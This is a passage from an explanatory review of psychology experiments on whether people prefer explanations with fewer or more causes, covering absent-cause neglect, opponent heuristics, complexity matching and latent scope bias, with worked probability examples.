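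The higher likelihoods for one disease in the 2022 study depended on how the stories were worded. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, had found the opposite, that people use simplicity as a cue to priors but complexity as a cue to how well an explanation fits. In the supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo compared the two sets of stories with 571 new participants. Their own version said in one sentence that Tritchet's syndrome "can cause sore minttels and can cause purple spots," and people who read it gave the single disease a likelihood 7 points higher than the pair. Johnson and colleagues had used a separate sentence for each symptom, and people who read that version gave the pair a likelihood 6 points higher.

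The single sentence seems to have suggested that the two symptoms come together. Suppose each symptom appears in 80 percent of patients. Two diseases that act independently will produce both symptoms 64 percent of the time (80 percent of 80 percent). A single disease whose symptoms tend to come together will produce both more often, up to 80 percent of the time. So people who made this assumption were right to give the single disease a higher likelihood. Participants who assumed it more strongly tended to give the single disease a higher likelihood, although the correlation was only 0.15. In any case, people do not seem to apply a fixed rule that fewer causes mean a higher likelihood.

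### The clock with two problems

People may also go wrong by comparing explanations other than the ones they were asked about. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2024) presents three studies with 982 participants in total. The researchers suspected that people treat explanations as agnostic, leaving other causes open, even when the wording makes them atheist, ruling other causes out.

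The main example is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems. Worn gears always make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction always makes it skip hours. The three faults are equally common and independent of each other. Because each fault always produces its effects, the odds of misplaced spring-plugs versus the other two faults together depend only on the prior probabilities.

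| Clocks with each fault | Reading | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agnostic | 20% | 4% | 5:1 |
| 20% | Atheist | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4:1 |
| 80% | Agnostic | 80% | 64% | 5:4 |
| 80% | Atheist | 3.2% | 12.8% | 1:4 |

When the faults are rare, one fault is more probable than two on either reading. When they are common, the two readings give different answers. Suppose each fault has a base rate of 80 percent. On the atheist reading, the one-fault explanation requires the other two faults to be absent, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 percent. The two-fault explanation requires only one absence, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent. For any base rate p, the atheist odds of one fault against two are (1 − p):p, so one fault is more probable when p is below 50 percent, and two faults are more probable when it is above. Changing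 p from 20 to 80 percent reverses the odds from 4:1 to 1:4.

Among 1,000 clocks in which each fault has a base rate of 80 percent, about 928 would run slow and skip hours, and 512 of those would have all three faults. Only 32 would have misplaced spring-plugs alone, while 128 would have worn gears and a winding malfunction but correctly placed spring-plugs. In the atheist question, people must compare the 32 with the 128. Someone who overlooks the requirement that the other faults be absent instead compares the 800 clocks that have misplaced spring-plugs with the 640 that have both of the other faults, and picks the spring-plugs.

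Most earlier experiments could not reveal this mistake. Their questions referred to "A" or "B and C" without specifying whether the other causes were absent, so either reading was reasonable. In many of these experiments, both readings also favored the same answer.

In the first study, 291 participants therefore read explanations that stated the absences, such as "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)." They judged three stories, about clocks, ultraviolet waves and soil. In each story, the three causes each occurred in 20 percent of cases or each in 80 percent, and a picture of 100 cases showed how often they occurred together. Participants answered on a scale from −5 to 5, scored so that positive numbers favor one cause. Anyone who took the absences into account should have favored two causes at 80 percent as strongly as they favored one cause at 20 percent.

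When people judged which explanation was more probable given the two effects, they favored one cause by an average of 1.84 points at 20 percent and still favored it by 1.13 points at 80 percent. Of the 96 people whose answers to this question the researchers could classify, 43 percent always favored one cause, which is the agnostic pattern. Only 14 percent favored one cause when causes were rare and two when they were common, which is the atheist pattern. The rest fit neither pattern. The 14 percent may overstate how many people took the absences into account, because each person judged only three stories, and about one in eight would have matched each pattern if they had all guessed.

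A person might also ignore the 80 percent figure and rely on a belief that clock faults are rare. To check for this, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked participants how common they thought the causes were in real life. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent but did not predict which explanation people favored.

The wording of the question might have tilted the results, because the researchers asked what had "caused" the two problems, and a single fault that causes both may seem more responsible for them. In a follow-up, they asked only how likely the clock was to have each of the eight combinations of faults, from none to all three. Rating every combination made it hard to read "spring-plugs only" as "spring-plugs and perhaps something else." Participants still favored one cause in their posterior judgments when causes were common, so careless reading of the answer options is a less likely explanation.

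Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that people may leave out absent causes because there are so many of them. Suppose Alice gets a glass of water because she is thirsty. A full account would add that she was not watering her plants, putting out a fire or studying how water bends light. People don't think through such a list, and when causes are rare, leaving it out usually doesn't change which explanation is more likely. Some participants also seem to have counted only the causes that were present. One wrote that the complex explanation was less likely because it needed "two separate events as opposed to one single event."

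### When the absent causes matter

In the clock story, the absent faults make no difference to what anyone observes. A clock with misplaced spring-plugs runs slow and skips hours whether or not its gears are also worn, so people may have ignored the gears. The second study, with 389 participants, compared stories like this with stories in which the absent causes did affect what was observed.

One pair of stories was about three factory machines that need oil. In the version where absences don't matter, machine A takes mineral and synthetic oil, machine B takes mineral oil and machine C takes synthetic oil. One day, someone has used both kinds. Refilling machine A accounts for this whether or not anyone also refilled B or C. In the version where absences matter, machine A takes 4 ounces of oil and machines B and C take 2 ounces each. One day, someone has used exactly 4 ounces. Refilling machine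 A accounts for this only if nobody refilled B or C.

In the second version, the agnostic reading no longer justifies preferring one cause. A person who prefers one fault at 80 percent in the clock example has at least answered the agnostic question correctly, but with the 4 ounces of oil, both readings give the same answer. Suppose that each machine needs a refill on 80 percent of days. B and C both need none on only 4 percent of the days when A needs oil, so A accounts for exactly 4 ounces on 3.2 percent of all days. B and C both need oil on 64 percent of days, and A needs none on a fifth of those, so B and C account for the 4 ounces on 12.8 percent of all days. Machine A is therefore only a quarter as likely to be the explanation as B and C together, even if the explanation mentions only machine A.

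The third study, with 302 participants, gave the absent causes effects of their own. Machine A used 100 watts in high-power mode and 10 watts in low-power mode. Machines B and C each used 50 watts in high-power mode and 5 watts in low-power mode. Participants learned that the machines were using 110 watts in total, which could mean that only A was in high-power mode or that only B and C were. A comparison group read the same story, except that the machines were either on or off and used 100 watts in total.

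The table gives the average posterior judgments in both studies and the share of people who matched each pattern.

| Version of the stories | Score at 20% | Score at 80% | Agnostic pattern | Atheist pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, absences don't matter | 3.0 | 1.7 | 63% | 16% |
| Second study, absences matter | 3.2 | 0.7 | 52% | 34% |
| Third study, on or off | 2.5 | −0.9 | 29% | 49% |
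| Third study, high or low power | 2.2 | −1.9 | 19% | 55% |

In the second study, making the absences matter weakened the preference for one cause but did not reverse it. In the third, describing the absences as a low-power mode did reverse it, and the preference for two causes at 80 percent was then about as strong as the preference for one cause at 20 percent. Participants also wrote their own explanations before they saw the researchers' versions, and these followed much the same pattern. In the second study, 4 percent of them mentioned an absent cause when absences didn't matter, compared with 23 percent when absences did. This is evidence against the idea that people were merely confused by the word "not" in the answers.

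These results support the idea that people overlook absent causes, though they are less clear than the table may suggest. The version of the second study where absences matter and the on-or-off version of the third had the same logical structure, but their scores at 80 percent differ by 1.6 points. The changes that the researchers were testing moved the score by only about one point each. The third study had different participants and used two kinds of story instead of four, and either could have caused the difference. The researchers also predicted that the low-power wording would have a larger effect when causes were common. They could show this for prior judgments but not for posterior scores, which the wording lowered overall.

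The third study helps rule out some other explanations. If people assumed that all causes are rare, or that causes seldom occur together, they should have assumed the same about high-power modes. But in the high-power and low-power version, both explanations specify the state of all three machines. Neither has fewer causes, so a preference for fewer causes would not favor either one.

Causes with a base rate above 50 percent are not unusual outside the laboratory. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo mention regions with widespread poverty, where poor schooling and unaffordable housing may each affect most people. If such causes also reinforce each other, the combined explanation is even more probable. The distinction between the two readings also matters in court. A defense lawyer may argue both that someone else committed the crime and that the defendant did not, and the jury has to judge the two claims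 together.

### Explanations as recipes

*Doing things efficiently* (Sehl, Denison and Friedman, 2024) suggests that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like simple ways of getting things done. The researchers ran seven experiments with 2,820 participants, according to the abstract that Neuroscience News reprinted in *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Some participants chose the more appealing explanation of an outcome, while others chose the more appealing way to bring it about.

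In *Brain Lessons*, an essay for trial lawyers, Rost quotes one of the problems. Gozo flies are usually gray, but they turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. One group explained why a certain fly was purple, and the other chose what to feed a fly to make it purple. Both groups preferred the single cause when the problems gave no statistics.

When the researchers added information in later problems about how reliable or common the causes were, the preference for one cause often weakened and sometimes reversed, for both explanations and methods. In one problem, Tulver rocks become purple 90 percent of the time after exposure to ancon and rough 90 percent of the time after exposure to bancon. After exposure to cancon, they become both purple and rough 65 percent of the time. Rost reports that people were more likely to choose the two causes, both as an explanation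 and as a method, when the pair produced the result 80 or 90 percent of the time and the single cause only 65 percent.

For someone who wants a purple, rough rock, using ancon and bancon together is the better choice. If they act independently, they work 81 percent of the time. But how likely an explanation is also depends on how often rocks are exposed to the molecules. Suppose each molecule reaches one rock in ten, independently of the others. Out of 10,000 rocks, 1,000 will be exposed to cancon, and about 650 of those will turn purple and rough. Only 100 will be exposed to both ancon and bancon, and about 81 of those will turn purple and rough. So cancon is about eight times as likely to be the cause, even though it is less reliable. The two-molecule explanation becomes more likely only when the molecules are common.

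People who switched to two causes in both tasks may therefore have answered the question about explanation as if it asked how to produce the effect. This would fit the idea that the two judgments share a mechanism. It would also mean that reliability figures can lead people to prefer two causes to one for a poor reason. But people do consider how common causes are when they have that information. In *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, a University of Waterloo press release about the experiments, Sehl says that a cause became more appealing the more common and reliable it was.

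The similarity between the two tasks suggests, but does not prove, that the same habit of thought is behind both. Both groups chose between the same two options, so two separate habits could have produced similar answers. The question Rost quotes also asks which explanation is most "appealing," not which is most probable. A taste for what Friedman calls "doing more with less" therefore seems to explain the preference in satisfaction ratings better than it explains mistakes about probability. Those ratings barely changed when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo supplied the numbers.

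### Easier to think about

A single cause is also easier to read, picture and remember than two, and people may mistake that ease for a sign that the explanation is true. In a related proposal, Pacer and Lombrozo suggested that explanations with fewer root causes are more compact to store and pass on. To test the role of ease, an experimenter has to change how hard an explanation is to think about while keeping the number of causes the same.

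The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports experiments that did so. People sometimes overestimated the posterior probability of the simple explanation, as in earlier work. But this bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation in a more accessible way, and also after participants had seen several similar problems. The complex explanation had as many causes as before, so the number of causes alone cannot account for the bias. The researchers suggest that people prefer whatever is easier to process. However, the clearer description and the practice could also have reduced the bias by helping people work out the probabilities.

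The preprint also disputes the claim that people overestimate the prior probability of simple explanations. It reports that people made mathematical errors in favor of complex ones. The 2022 estimates show how this could happen. A person who thinks that each disease affects 33 percent of aliens should give two independent diseases a prior of about 11 percent. The participants gave the pair 23 percent on average. Some of that excess may come from averaging widely differing estimates, but participants still seem to have overestimated the pair's probability. If so, they rated one disease as more probable than two, but by a smaller margin than they should have.

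People seem to favor one cause more to be accurate than to save effort. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, another preprint, reports two studies with 766 participants. The researchers asked people to aim for either accuracy or efficiency, and then to report what information they had used. People used simplicity more when they aimed for accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were a shortcut, and they usually used it together with the probabilities. Judgments that drew on simplicity were slower and more accurate.

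This is good evidence that people don't use simplicity as a deliberate shortcut, but ease could still influence their judgments. People can report that they considered the number of causes, but they may not notice that one explanation felt easier than another. The evidence also doesn't contradict Sehl and her colleagues, who use "efficiency" to refer to how many causes a method or an explanation uses, not how quickly someone reaches a judgment.

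### Which mechanisms can work together

Overlooking absent causes can't be the only mechanism. On Zorg, 39 percent of students chose one disease even when the agnostic odds were 1:10 against it. The atheist odds were worse, so no reading of the explanations justified that choice. Some students may have taken the smaller number of causes as a sign of probability, or misjudged the numbers.

The clock study may contain another sign of a second mechanism. Besides collecting the posterior judgments, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked other participants which kind of clock they would be more likely to pick at random, before anyone knew of a problem. Each fault always produces its effects, so the odds are the same for both questions, and someone who merely overlooked absent faults would answer both the same way. But participants favored one fault more strongly when they had two problems to explain. At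 80 percent, the average was 1.13 in the posterior judgments and 0.11 in the judgments about a random clock. At 20 percent, the averages were 1.84 and 0.82.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo offer three possible reasons for this gap. People may count simplicity twice, first when they estimate the prior and again when they judge the posterior. They may also be more likely to use the rule of thumb that the simplest explanation is usually correct when they see the options as explanations and not just as kinds of clock. Finally, having something to explain may draw their attention to the causes that would produce it, making them more likely to forget the absent ones. The gap appeared again in the second study but was not significant in the third, and the researchers leave testing the three ideas to later work.

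Ease of processing and the neglect of absent causes may also reinforce each other. In the clock study, both answer options mention all three faults and are about equally long, so the one-fault answer is not much easier to read. It becomes easier to think about only once a person ignores that the gears are sound and the winding mechanism works. The corresponding information is hard to ignore in the high-power and low-power story, because every machine adds its own watts to the total. That story also makes the two explanations equally complicated, so either mechanism, or both, could explain why the bias disappears.

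## When people prefer more causes

On Zorg, diseases always cause their symptoms, so one explanation can be more probable than the other only if its prior is higher. In most real problems, causes sometimes fail to produce their effects. An explanation with more causes may then fit the facts better, and this can outweigh a lower prior.

Suppose that out of 1,000 aliens, 100 have only D1 and 90 have only D2 and D3. D1 produces both of Treda's symptoms 40 percent of the time. D2 and D3 each produce one of the symptoms 80 percent of the time, independently, so an alien with both diseases has both symptoms 64 percent of the time. The odds of D1 against the pair are

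(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.09 × 0.64) = 0.0400 / 0.0576 = 25/36

40 aliens have both symptoms because of D1, and about 58 have them because of D2 and D3, so the doctor should lean toward two diseases even though D1 alone is slightly more common than the pair. The two explanations would be equally probable only if D1 produced both symptoms about 58 percent of the time.

### One rule for priors and another for fit

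Johnson and colleagues propose an opponent heuristic account, in which people handle this trade-off with two opposing rules of thumb. People take fewer causes as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and more causes as a sign that it fits the evidence well. An exact calculation would require probabilities that people seldom have, while a fixed habit, such as always settling on two causes, would be too rigid. With two rules, people can give more weight to whichever one suits the problem.

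For example, suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is common but doesn't explain the stomach ache well. Allergies and a stomach virus rarely occur together, but someone with both would probably be sneezing and have a stomach ache.

To measure the two rules separately, the researchers gave 71 people stories about creatures such as elves that included no information about probabilities. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only one disease, which can cause two symptoms, or two diseases that can cause one each. The other group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. Both groups answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favor one disease. On average, the first group thought an elf was more likely to have one disease (2.19), and the second thought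 the elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms (−1.41).

In a follow-up, 173 people rated each explanation on a separate scale from 0 to 10. The pattern was the same, but the effect on fit was much smaller. The average prior rating was 5.53 for one disease and 2.95 for two, and the average likelihood rating was 7.10 for one and 7.51 for two.

Nothing in the stories implied that two diseases would fit better. If "can cause" means the same probability for every symptom, and the symptoms occur independently, the explanations fit equally well. The result also depends on wording. It reversed when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used their own version of the stories, though they could not tell which difference between the versions was responsible. But one finding in the supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* supports the idea that people take complexity as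 a sign of fit. People who read the original wording thought the two symptoms were less likely to go together in an alien with two diseases than in an alien with one. This belief should have led them to give the single disease the higher likelihood, but they gave it to the pair.

People seem to make a similar mistake with graphs. In an earlier study that Johnson and colleagues describe, people chose trend lines that were more complex than the data justified. They also thought the more complex lines fit the data better when the actual fit was the same.

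### When causes sometimes fail

The opponent heuristic account predicts that people will prefer a single cause most strongly when causes always produce their effects, because then nobody has to guess how well a cause fits the evidence. The preference should be weaker when causes only sometimes produce their effects.

Johnson and colleagues tested this with 66 people, who chose the most satisfying explanation in four stories like Treda's. To make the two explanations fit the symptoms almost equally well, they made the single disease less reliable than each disease in the pair. For example, two diseases that each cause their symptom 90 percent of the time produce both symptoms 81 percent of the time, so the single disease caused both 80 percent of the time. The table gives preferences on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers again favor one disease.

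| Each disease in the pair causes its symptom | The single disease causes both symptoms | Preference for the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% of the time | 3.81 |
| 90% | 80% | 3.00 |
| 80% | 65% | 2.50 |
| 70% | 50% | 2.48 |

People favored one disease in every version, but less so when the diseases sometimes failed. They might have just compared the printed numbers and preferred 90 to 80. The researchers reply that the preference should then have kept falling as the numbers moved further apart, but it barely changed between the last two rows. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because only that last step counts against the explanation. The gap between the numbers grows by 10, 5 and 5 points, while the preference falls by 0.81, 0.50 and 0.02.

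A supplementary experiment with 145 people provides better evidence because one of its versions had no numbers to compare. The average preference for one disease was 3.57 when the diseases always caused their symptoms and 2.90 when each did so in "many, but not all" cases. The vague wording should have strengthened the preference, since two diseases that each sometimes fail to cause their symptoms will produce both symptoms less often than one disease that fails equally often. So the uncertainty itself seems to weaken the preference. When the story gave percentages of 80 and 90, the preference fell further, to 2.00. Part of that drop is justified because the percentages made the two explanations fit the symptoms equally well, but people may also have compared the printed numbers out of habit.

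The shift is not always large. In another study, 99 people estimated the probability that an elf's three symptoms came from one, two or three diseases. When the diseases always caused their symptoms, the average estimates were 68, 21 and 13 percent. When the diseases "sometimes" caused them, the averages were 63, 24 and 14 percent, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Still, experiments in which every cause always produces its effects probably overstate how strongly people favor a single cause in everyday problems.

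### Waves and volleyball teams

People also expect some kinds of events to have more causes than others. Johnson and colleagues wrote stories about physical systems, living things, artifacts and social life, including one about ultraviolet waves with abnormal patterns and another about a volleyball team's strengths. Different groups judged the priors, the likelihoods, the most likely explanation, and whether such events usually have one cause or several. Positive numbers in the table mean that judgments favored one cause.

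| Judgment | Physical | Biological | Artifact | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Likelihood | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Most likely explanation, causes always work | 2.76 | 2.59 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Most likely explanation, causes sometimes fail | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Usual number of causes | 0.26 | −1.62 | 0.79 | −2.97 |

People expected social events to have several causes, and they preferred single-cause explanations least for those events. This fits the idea that people adjust their priors to the subject, but general expectations can't explain every result. For example, people were most inclined to expect a single cause for artifacts, yet they preferred single-cause explanations less for artifacts than for living things.

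In the social stories, people thought that one cause and two causes were about equally probable beforehand and that two causes fit better. This should have led them to choose two causes, but they favored one. The researchers suggest that people had less need to use complexity as a sign of fit because the stories about explanations stated how reliably each cause worked. Having something to explain may also matter. In the clock study by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, people favored one fault more strongly when explaining a clock's problems than when guessing which kind of clock they would pick at random. The question about priors in the social stories was also about a random pick.

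### When either cause would be enough

People may prefer an explanation with more causes, depending on how the causes combine. In Liquin and Lombrozo's *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults read a one-cause and a two-cause explanation with one of three causal structures. The examples in the table adapt the stories about Zorg and the Gozo flies.

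| How the two causes work | Example | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Each causes a different effect | Two diseases cause one symptom each | Strong preference for one cause |
| Together they cause one effect | A fly turns purple if it eats both alion and balion | Modest preference for one cause |
| Either causes the effect on its own | A fly turns purple if it eats either alion or balion | Preference for two causes |

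A preference for two causes is hard to justify in the last case. If each food always turns a fly purple, a fly that ate both is no more likely to be purple than a fly that ate one, so adding the second food lowers the explanation's prior probability without improving its fit to the evidence. The second food can improve the fit only if the foods sometimes fail to turn flies purple.

Suppose that each food works with probability q, independently of the other. A fly that eats both turns purple with probability

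1 − (1 − q)² = q(2 − q)

Adding the second food therefore multiplies the likelihood by 2 − q, which is less than 2. If a proportion p of flies eat each food, and eating one doesn't change a fly's chance of eating the other, adding the second food also multiplies the prior by p. Two foods are a more probable explanation than one only if p(2 − q) is greater than 1, which requires more than half of all flies to eat each food. If each food works 80 percent of the time and 10 percent of flies eat it, the odds are 25:3 in favor of one food.

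People who favor two causes here may believe that the causes are very common, or they may be thinking about what would guarantee the effect. When Liquin and Lombrozo stated the base rates and likelihoods and matched them, the preference for one cause weakened, and the preference for two causes sometimes reversed. Both preferences therefore seem to depend partly on guesses people make when they don't have these numbers.

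### Good answers to everyday questions

In a 2017 study led by the psychologist Jeffrey Zemla, people rated explanations of real events as better when they included more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe one question from the study, which was why China's population wasn't decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine for breaking the rule. A third combined these two answers.

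In this experiment, 90 people each read one answer to each of six questions and rated whether it was a good explanation. For every question, the combined answer had a higher average rating than the two shorter answers taken together. Of the 90 people, 75 gave higher average ratings to the combined answers they read than to the shorter ones. However, the combined answer was rated significantly higher than the stronger of the two shorter answers for only three of the six questions.

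These results don't contradict the Zorg experiments, because the participants here weren't judging which explanation was true. A combined answer can't be more probable than either of its parts, but someone who assumes that all the answers are true has no reason to penalize the longer one, and may learn more from it. That assumption can be wrong. One of the answers about China mentioned a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

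Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make an outcome seem inevitable. If so, people are judging an explanation by its likelihood, which is how probable the explanation makes the outcome. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* supports this idea. In that study, people preferred explanations that named several factors sufficient for the effect over those that named only the factor that differed between two situations.

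*Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, the Psychonomic Society's commentary on the 2017 study, suggests a simpler reason, which is that people may have learned that events like these usually have several causes. Before reading any answers, participants said that a good one should include several reasons, with averages between 3.8 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale for the six questions. This explanation also fits the finding that people expect social events to have several causes. But most of the combined answers had more causes than participants had said a good answer needed, and they still rated them highly.

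### Number of causes, rated complexity and length

The combined answers had more causes than the shorter ones, but they also had more words and more detail, and any of these differences could have raised the ratings. A longer explanation doesn't always have more causes. A long description of how one disease damages the liver has only one cause, while "stress and lack of sleep" has two causes in five words. Technical terms can also make an explanation seem complex, whatever its length or number of causes.

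In the first experiment of the 2017 study, the researchers measured these things separately. They collected 24 answers to eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. They counted the words in each answer and diagrammed its causes to count the root causes. Then 235 people each read and rated one answer. The table shows how strongly four measures correlated with how good people thought an answer was, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

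| Measure | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| How well written people thought the answer was | 0.79 |
| Number of root causes | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.60 |
| How complex people thought the answer was | 0.49 |

The number of root causes and the number of words each predicted quality when the researchers considered them together, so people weren't merely responding to length. But when the researchers added ratings of how well written the answers were, length no longer predicted quality, and the correlation for root causes fell to 0.43, just short of significance. Twenty-four answers are too few to reliably separate features that tend to go together, and better writers may also know more about the causes.

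Some of the disagreement about simplicity arises because researchers use the word for different measures. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* notes that researchers have proposed several formal definitions, one of which counts unobserved or unexplained causes. The Zorg experiments varied the number of causes and made people choose between competing explanations. In the 2017 study, the answers often also differed in length and detail, and people rated them one at a time. A person could therefore prefer one disease to two in the Zorg experiments and the longer answer about China without contradiction.

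### Describing how causes work

An explanation can name a cause without describing the mechanism by which it works. For example, "Worn gears made the clock run slow" doesn't describe how worn teeth slip past each other. In *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (2023), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues tested whether describing mechanisms changes how people judge explanations with several causes.

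Across five experiments, the preference for fewer causes weakened when explanations included mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues argue that people often judge explanations without mechanisms by how likely they are to be correct, but that mechanisms let people also judge how well an explanation helps them understand. An explanation with more causes has more connections between causes and effects, so it can include more information about how things work and give people a greater sense of understanding. The lack of mechanisms may be one reason people favored one disease in the Zorg stories, which listed what each disease causes but not how.

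However, a sense of understanding is weak evidence that someone has learned anything. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five studies on why explanations feel satisfying, using real questions such as why some stars explode. People were more satisfied when they thought they had learned more, and the last study found that this belief was at least partly responsible for their satisfaction. But multiple-choice and recall tests gave little evidence that satisfaction was related to actual learning. People may therefore rate a detailed explanation with several causes highly because it seems informative, even if they don't remember or understand it any better.

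### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Treda's two symptoms are a simple event, so one disease seems sufficient. China's population is a complicated subject, so people expect several reasons. As a first check, the researchers had new participants rate the complexity of the questions from the 2017 study. The new participants gave higher ratings to the questions that the original participants had said needed more complex answers. Lim and Oppenheimer acknowledge that this is not a fair test, because the questions were not designed for it.

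They then ran four studies of their own. In the first, 286 people read about a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee. Some versions gave one detail about what had happened, and others gave three. For example, the university was having a great year because it had entered a national top twenty, and the longer version added that its graduates were doing well and its new students had excellent grades. People rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.59 for events with three details and 4.95 for those with one.

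The number of details mattered less than what the event was. People rated the complexity of the explanation needed for the baseball team's losing seasons at 5.60 when the story gave one detail, but only 4.93 for the university's success when the story gave three. Ratings of an event's complexity and of its explanation's complexity may also be related simply because people used the same scale for both, so someone who gave the event a high number could have repeated it for the explanation.

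The other studies make this less of a concern because they used different measures. In one, people wrote their own explanations, and in another they rated how satisfying an explanation was. The last study varied the event's complexity in another way, by using details that were either consistent or inconsistent, such as a mix of good and bad news. Lim and Oppenheimer found evidence of matching in all four studies.

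Matching makes sense when each detail of an event is likely to have its own cause. But a detailed event can have a simple cause, and a single explanation is often valuable because it accounts for many facts. People also don't always prefer more causes when there are more effects. When Johnson and colleagues described an elf with three symptoms, people still thought that one disease was by far the most probable explanation.

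### Choosing among causes already known

Sometimes people already know all the causes of an event and have to choose which to mention. After lightning starts a forest fire, people usually say that the lightning caused it, although they know the fire also needed oxygen. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Plural Causes* that this task differs from diagnosing Treda, where people have to work out which causes are present. A diagnosis of two diseases is less likely to be right because having both is rare, but that rarity is no reason to doubt two causes that someone has already observed.

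Psychologists have modeled this choice by assuming that people imagine how things could have gone differently. In one model, a cause is more important the more strongly it correlates with the outcome across these imagined cases. Konuk and colleagues extended the model to combinations of causes by treating "A and B" as a single event that occurs only when both do.

Naming more causes can make an explanation better or worse. Suppose you ate three dishes and got a stomachache, and any two of the dishes would have been enough to cause it. If you imagine that all eight combinations of eating or skipping each dish were equally likely, eating one particular dish has a correlation of 0.50 with getting a stomachache. Eating a particular pair has a correlation of 0.58, and eating all three has a correlation of 0.38. The pair does best because it guarantees a stomachache and is present in half of the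 cases where you get one. Eating all three dishes also guarantees a stomachache, but it happens in only a quarter of those cases.

In two experiments, people's judgments of a pair of causes depended on how probable the events were. Konuk and colleagues found that people couldn't have reached these judgments just by combining their opinions of each cause. This suggests that people can treat two causes as a single explanation rather than two separate ones. The models predicted most of the results, but existing theories couldn't account for some patterns in how people explained negative outcomes in the second experiment.

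*Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* (2026) found a similar balance between including enough and not including too much. People were given a set of supporting arguments and one irrelevant argument, and asked to explain why a claim held up against counterarguments. They chose sufficient, compact and minimal sets of arguments more often than two baselines predicted, although the researchers warn against reading too much into this preference. The task also involved arguments rather than causes, so it is only indirect evidence of how many causes people want.

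## The bias against explanations that predict unobserved effects

People also generally prefer explanations that predict more observed effects (broad manifest scope) and fewer effects that haven't been checked (narrow latent scope).

Khemlani and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that people like broad manifest scope, but both have limitations. In Read and Marcus-Newhall's experiment about Cheryl, pregnancy was the simpler explanation of her symptoms as well as the broader one. In a 2005 study by Preston and Epley, people found beliefs more meaningful and important when the beliefs could explain a wide variety of observations, but people can find a belief important without thinking it true.

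Still, people would often be right to prefer explanations with broad manifest scope. Suppose that one disease always causes a fever, an equally common disease always causes a fever and a rash, and 5 percent of people have a rash for some other reason. If a feverish patient has a rash, the odds are 20:1 in favor of the second disease. If nobody has checked for a rash, the odds are 1:1, as with the unseen net, yet people tend to favor the first disease.

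### Spells and blood tests

Khemlani and colleagues ran most of their experiments as puzzles set in the world of Harry Potter. Participants recruited online had to work out which spell had caused a victim's symptoms. In one puzzle, the spell Delimenta (the narrow explanation) causes lumps and spots, while Homorula (the broad explanation) causes lumps, spots and bumps. Nothing else is known to cause any of these symptoms. The victim, Daryl, has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps.

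Each person solved four puzzles like this and four control puzzles in which only the broad spell could explain the symptoms, for example because Daryl had bumps. The table shows the results for the puzzles in which either spell could explain the symptoms. Ratings run from −3 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely).

| Experiment | People | Task | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 30 | Write down the most satisfying explanation | 72% | 7% |
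| 1b | 31 | Rate how likely each spell is | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 1b, repeated without control puzzles | 15 | Rate how likely each spell is | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 1d | 26 | Choose the more likely spell | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 25 | Rate how likely each disease is | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 37 | Choose the most satisfying explanation of an odd event | 64% | 36% |

In Experiment 1a, people typed their answers, so they could write that either spell was possible. Only 21 percent of answers favored neither spell. The same people answered 95 percent of the control puzzles with the broad spell, so they had no general dislike of it. In 2024, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment with diseases and larger groups. When 92 people gave the most satisfying explanation, 55 percent of their answers favored the narrow disease and 37 percent were noncommittal. When 95 other people gave the most likely explanation,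 the figures were 62 and 32 percent. Noncommittal answers were more common than in the original experiment, but far more answers still favored the narrow disease than the broad one.

In Experiment 1b, people rated the likelihood of each spell separately, and the narrow spell's advantage was only 0.39 points on a scale six points long. The researchers also worried that the control puzzles had encouraged the preference. The broad spell was the right answer to all of them, so people might have picked the narrow spell elsewhere to even things out. But when 15 new people did the task without control puzzles, the narrow spell's advantage was 0.80 points.

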